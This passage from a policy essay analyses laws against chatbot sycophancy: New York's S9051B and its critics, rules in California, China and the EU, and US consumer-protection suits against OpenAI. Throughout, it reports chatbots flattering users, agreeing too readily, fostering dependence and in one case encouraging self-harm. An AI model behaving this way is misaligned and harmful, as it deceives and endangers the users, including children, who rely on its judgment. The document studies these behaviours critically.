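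The attorney general can also ask a court to make the company give up its profits from the violation, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a large company, losing a model would probably cost far more than the penalties.

The penalty could depend heavily on who counts the violations. When Pulipaka and colleagues had two AI graders mark the same 400 answers for sycophancy, one flagged 93 and the other 40. If each flagged answer were a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $2.3 million by the first grader's count and $1 million by the second's. The test measured whether models changed their positions, which is easier to grade than praise.

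The attorney general can write rules to carry out the law. A rule with examples of permitted and prohibited praise would remove much of this uncertainty and help companies that want to comply without making their chatbots cold.

### Objections and replies

#### Vagueness

CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that businesses could not tell in advance whether their products complied. The think tank ITIF made a similar objection in a report by Ambrose (2026), *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose argues that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic.

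Both quoted the first draft's wording, which the Senate had already replaced. The new wording weakens their objection somewhat, because a company no longer has to judge when flattery outweighs safety, but also strengthens it, because the company now has to worry about every compliment.

Ambrose's example is not very persuasive, since few people would call "thank you" flattery. Researchers disagree about many kinds of sycophancy, but those Ye and colleagues surveyed recognized unwarranted praise fairly readily. However, the law's clause omits the word "unwarranted", so it doesn't explicitly protect praise that a student has earned.

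The criticism also comes from outside industry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). She said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins.

#### Useful tools

In a memo that Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates to May 9, the Business Council argued that the bill would effectively keep minors from using increasingly essential technology. It mentioned homework tools, language lessons and aids for people with disabilities. It also argued that students from poorer families would lose most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor.

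This overstates the effect of the flattery clause, since a company can stop a tutor from flattering students without withdrawing the tutor. The twelve categories together could have a greater effect, because a company that has to remove opinions, much of the chatbot's memory and any hint of a relationship might decide not to serve minors in New York.

Legislators met several of the Council's demands. They dropped the pronoun ban, private lawsuits, and the mention of developers who only supply a model, but they did not add an exemption for education. CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13. It warned that teenagers would move to foreign or underground companions, but offered no evidence of how many would.

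Companies have a commercial interest in these arguments. In the NPR investigation *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition of "companion" would also protect the assistants that earn these companies the most, though this doesn't make the objections wrong.

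#### Age checks

The Business Council pointed out that the bill defines a covered minor as someone the company knows to be a minor, which suggests that companies needn't investigate, but in practice the bill requires them to check everyone's age. Adults would have to hand over sensitive information to use an ordinary chatbot.

Ambrose adds that identity checks make people reveal who they are, and that not every adult has government identification. She considers estimating age from a photograph less intrusive. She prefers a "child flag" that parents would set once on a device and that apps would have to respect.

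The law's rules on deletion and alternatives to identification reduce these risks. A company could also avoid age checks by giving everyone in New York the restricted version. That would be an easy choice if the law banned only flattery, but few companies will want to remove memory and opinions from a product that adults pay for.

#### Users who like sycophancy

Ambrose also argues that banning sycophancy would remove much of chatbots' appeal. She cites Cheng and colleagues' experiments in Science as proof that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad.

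Those experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show that people prefer sycophancy to a kind and honest answer. And if a 14-year-old customer prefers bad advice, that is a reason for concern.

Her other evidence is Anthropic's finding that 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic. She concludes from this that a ban would cover too much technology. But the New York law covers features that produce flattery "at any point". If 9% of answers were sycophantic and each answer were independent, a user who received twenty answers would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one sycophantic one.

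Ambrose would rather let parents set how much sycophancy a child's chatbot may show. Families could then choose different levels, but the setting would protect only children whose parents knew about it and used it.

#### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech because of its content. Ambrose argues that rules about what chatbots may say to children probably violate it, and that age checks can cut off adults who can't or won't prove their age.

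The flattery clause is open to this objection because whether a reply is legal depends on its content. For example, a chatbot could lawfully tell a user that his forecast has no support, but might break the law by calling it brilliant. New York could answer that it is regulating the design of a product for children, and that the law does not limit flattery for adults who pass an age check.

Existing court decisions don't settle the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.ai's output was protected speech. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision helps New York defend age checks in general, but it concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors, which is very different from compliments.

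#### What the sponsors say

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, said at the signing that it puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children". She also criticized AI companies for profiting from underage users, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Hochul described a 16-year-old whose chatbot had encouraged him to end his life.

These reasons for regulating chatbots are strongest for the clauses on self-harm and pretended relationships, but they don't settle what counts as flattery. The closest thing to a reply about tutors came when Gonzalez introduced the bill. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, a representative of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, praised chatbots for letting students practice skills when no teacher is available, and supported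 the bill as a way to keep those benefits while setting clear boundaries.

#### Court challenges

No one appears to have challenged S9051B in court as of early December 2026. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has sued over two other New York laws.

On November 13, NetChoice sued to stop a law that requires warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) says this forces companies to act as the state's mouthpieces. That argument would apply better to disclosure rules than to a ban on flattery. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice is also challenging the SAFE for Kids Act under the First Amendment.

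The second case could affect S9051B indirectly. If a court blocked the SAFE rules, companies would have to keep using the fallback methods for checking age. If the court ruled that age checks burden adults' speech too much, opponents of S9051B could use the same reasoning.

### California, China and the European Union

#### California's risk assessments

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. According to Levy, the law makes companies examine how their chatbots could harm children and explain what they did to prevent it, and an independent auditor must then review them. Gluck told LaCasse that California also bars emotionally manipulative behavior and requires better parental controls.

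Ambrose reports that the bill, as proposed, would have prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses. The word "excessively" would allow a tutor to say "good question", but companies would have to guess how much flattery is excessive. A ban on emotional manipulation could cover a companion that flatters a lonely teenager to keep her talking, but it would be a poor fit for ordinary overpraise.

Unlike New York's list of banned outputs, an audit could examine whether a company's training rewarded flattery and whether managers released a more flattering version because users returned more often. The auditor would need access to the company's records, and whether auditors will look into these questions depends on the standards they work to.

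Some proposals would change how companies make decisions. Georgetown Law (2025) suggests separating revenue optimization from safety decisions and making named executives responsible for sycophancy. Such rules might have prevented OpenAI from letting a rise in daily return visits outweigh its staff's sense that GPT-4o was off. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes another approach, a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from creating emotional dependence, including through sycophancy. A court would then consider whose interests the chatbot served, which would address ulterior motives more directly than any list of forbidden phrases.

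#### China's rules on humanlike AI

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published a draft of the country's rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft covered products that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It barred companies from designing them to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave.

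These provisions address engagement-driven design more directly than New York's do, because they concern the product's purpose and apply even if no safety guardrail has failed. A compliment would matter mainly as part of a design that fosters dependence. The exit rule also directly addresses companions that try to keep users from ending a conversation.

#### European rules on manipulation

The EU has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, under Article 5 of the AI Act. To show that flattery broke the ban, a regulator would have to establish several things:

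1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to materially distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person made a decision he would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A legal claim over a chatbot saying "Good question" fails at almost every step. A dog groomer has a better case if a chatbot praised his forecast and he then spent $30,000 on a van. But the company could argue that the chatbot learned to flatter by accident, so the technique wasn't purposeful, and that he had wanted a van before the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty-decision experiment would not help him either, because ordinary sycophantic chatbots made people's decisions slightly more accurate on average.

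Article 5 also bans systems that cause this kind of harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This could protect children, but the article doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability. The bans cover only extreme cases, but the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could cover more ordinary forms of flattery. The European Commission intends it to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces in consumer products, and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties on companies yet. A rule on addictive design could apply to a chatbot that uses praise to bring people back, but might not apply to one that flatters people who rarely use it.

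### Deception and unfairness

Consumer-protection law can apply to flattery without mentioning it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices, and states have similar laws.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The simplest cases involve a claim that someone can check. Ambrose mentions a suit, announced in May 2026, in which Pennsylvania alleges that Character.AI falsely presented a chatbot as a licensed mental-health professional, a claim the state can check by looking up whether a license exists.

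A compliment such as "You have the instincts of a born founder" is harder to treat as deception, because it is an opinion and the company may never have promised that its chatbot's opinions were sound. A stronger case would compare the product with what the company said about it. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells its assistant not to flatter users. If a company published such a promise while knowingly selling a chatbot that flattered users, a state could argue that the promise misled people. This gives companies an incentive not to promise candor, because doing so exposes them to more legal risk.

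The state would also have to show that the information mattered. There is some evidence for this in the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, where people who learned that a chatbot might agree with them too readily became less inclined to use it again.

Unfairness doesn't depend on a false statement. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Each part raises a difficulty for a case about flattery:

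- **Injury:** a wasted $30,000 is substantial, but many flattered users lose nothing that a court could measure.
- **Avoidability:** a company could say that anyone can ignore a compliment or change the settings. The state could reply that warnings barely changed people's belief that they were right.
- **Benefits:** people enjoy validation, and some value it during a crisis. But a company could offer encouragement without endorsing a bad plan, so the benefit of flattery is only what it adds to honest kindness.

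Injury to consumers is also part of the test. If a chatbot tells a user he was right, and as a result he never apologizes to his brother, the brother may not count as a consumer, although he is also harmed.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general warned AI companies before suing. In a letter quoted by Crooks and Liars (2025), they insisted that companies reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and said inadequate safeguards might violate state laws. The letter put companies on notice, which could matter if one later claims it didn't know of the risk.

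Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (American Enterprise Institute), Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model, and lawmakers to use it to identify chatbot behaviors they might ban, whether or not Florida wins.

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that the company harmed children and deceived adults, according to Levy. Their most relevant claim to flattery is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to build trust. The states are treating agreeableness as a sales technique.

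OpenAI has acknowledged that it trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and released the April 2025 version despite some testers' doubts. The states go further and allege that the agreeableness was part of a deliberate design. They would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and intended, or evidence that the design was unfair regardless of intent.

OpenAI, however, has publicly called that release a mistake and says it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. These statements help OpenAI if its internal records support them, but they could become evidence of deception if the records show that managers knew praise was bringing people back and kept it for that reason.

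The two kinds of claim could also succeed separately. A court could decide that OpenAI failed to protect children from conversations about self-harm without ruling on the chatbot's compliments. Such a verdict would be expensive for OpenAI but would give other companies little reason to make their chatbots less flattering.

### The FTC's inquiry into companions

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers.

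The question about money is unusually relevant to flattery because a company's answer could show whether it tracks which behaviors keep users talking, and whether the staff who track them also decide what is safe. No academic researchers have had access to that information for their experiments.

The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The orders are therefore not evidence that any of the seven companies broke the law, and the inquiry can't by itself establish a violation. To get a ruling on flattering design, the FTC would have to bring a separate case and prove deception or unfairness.
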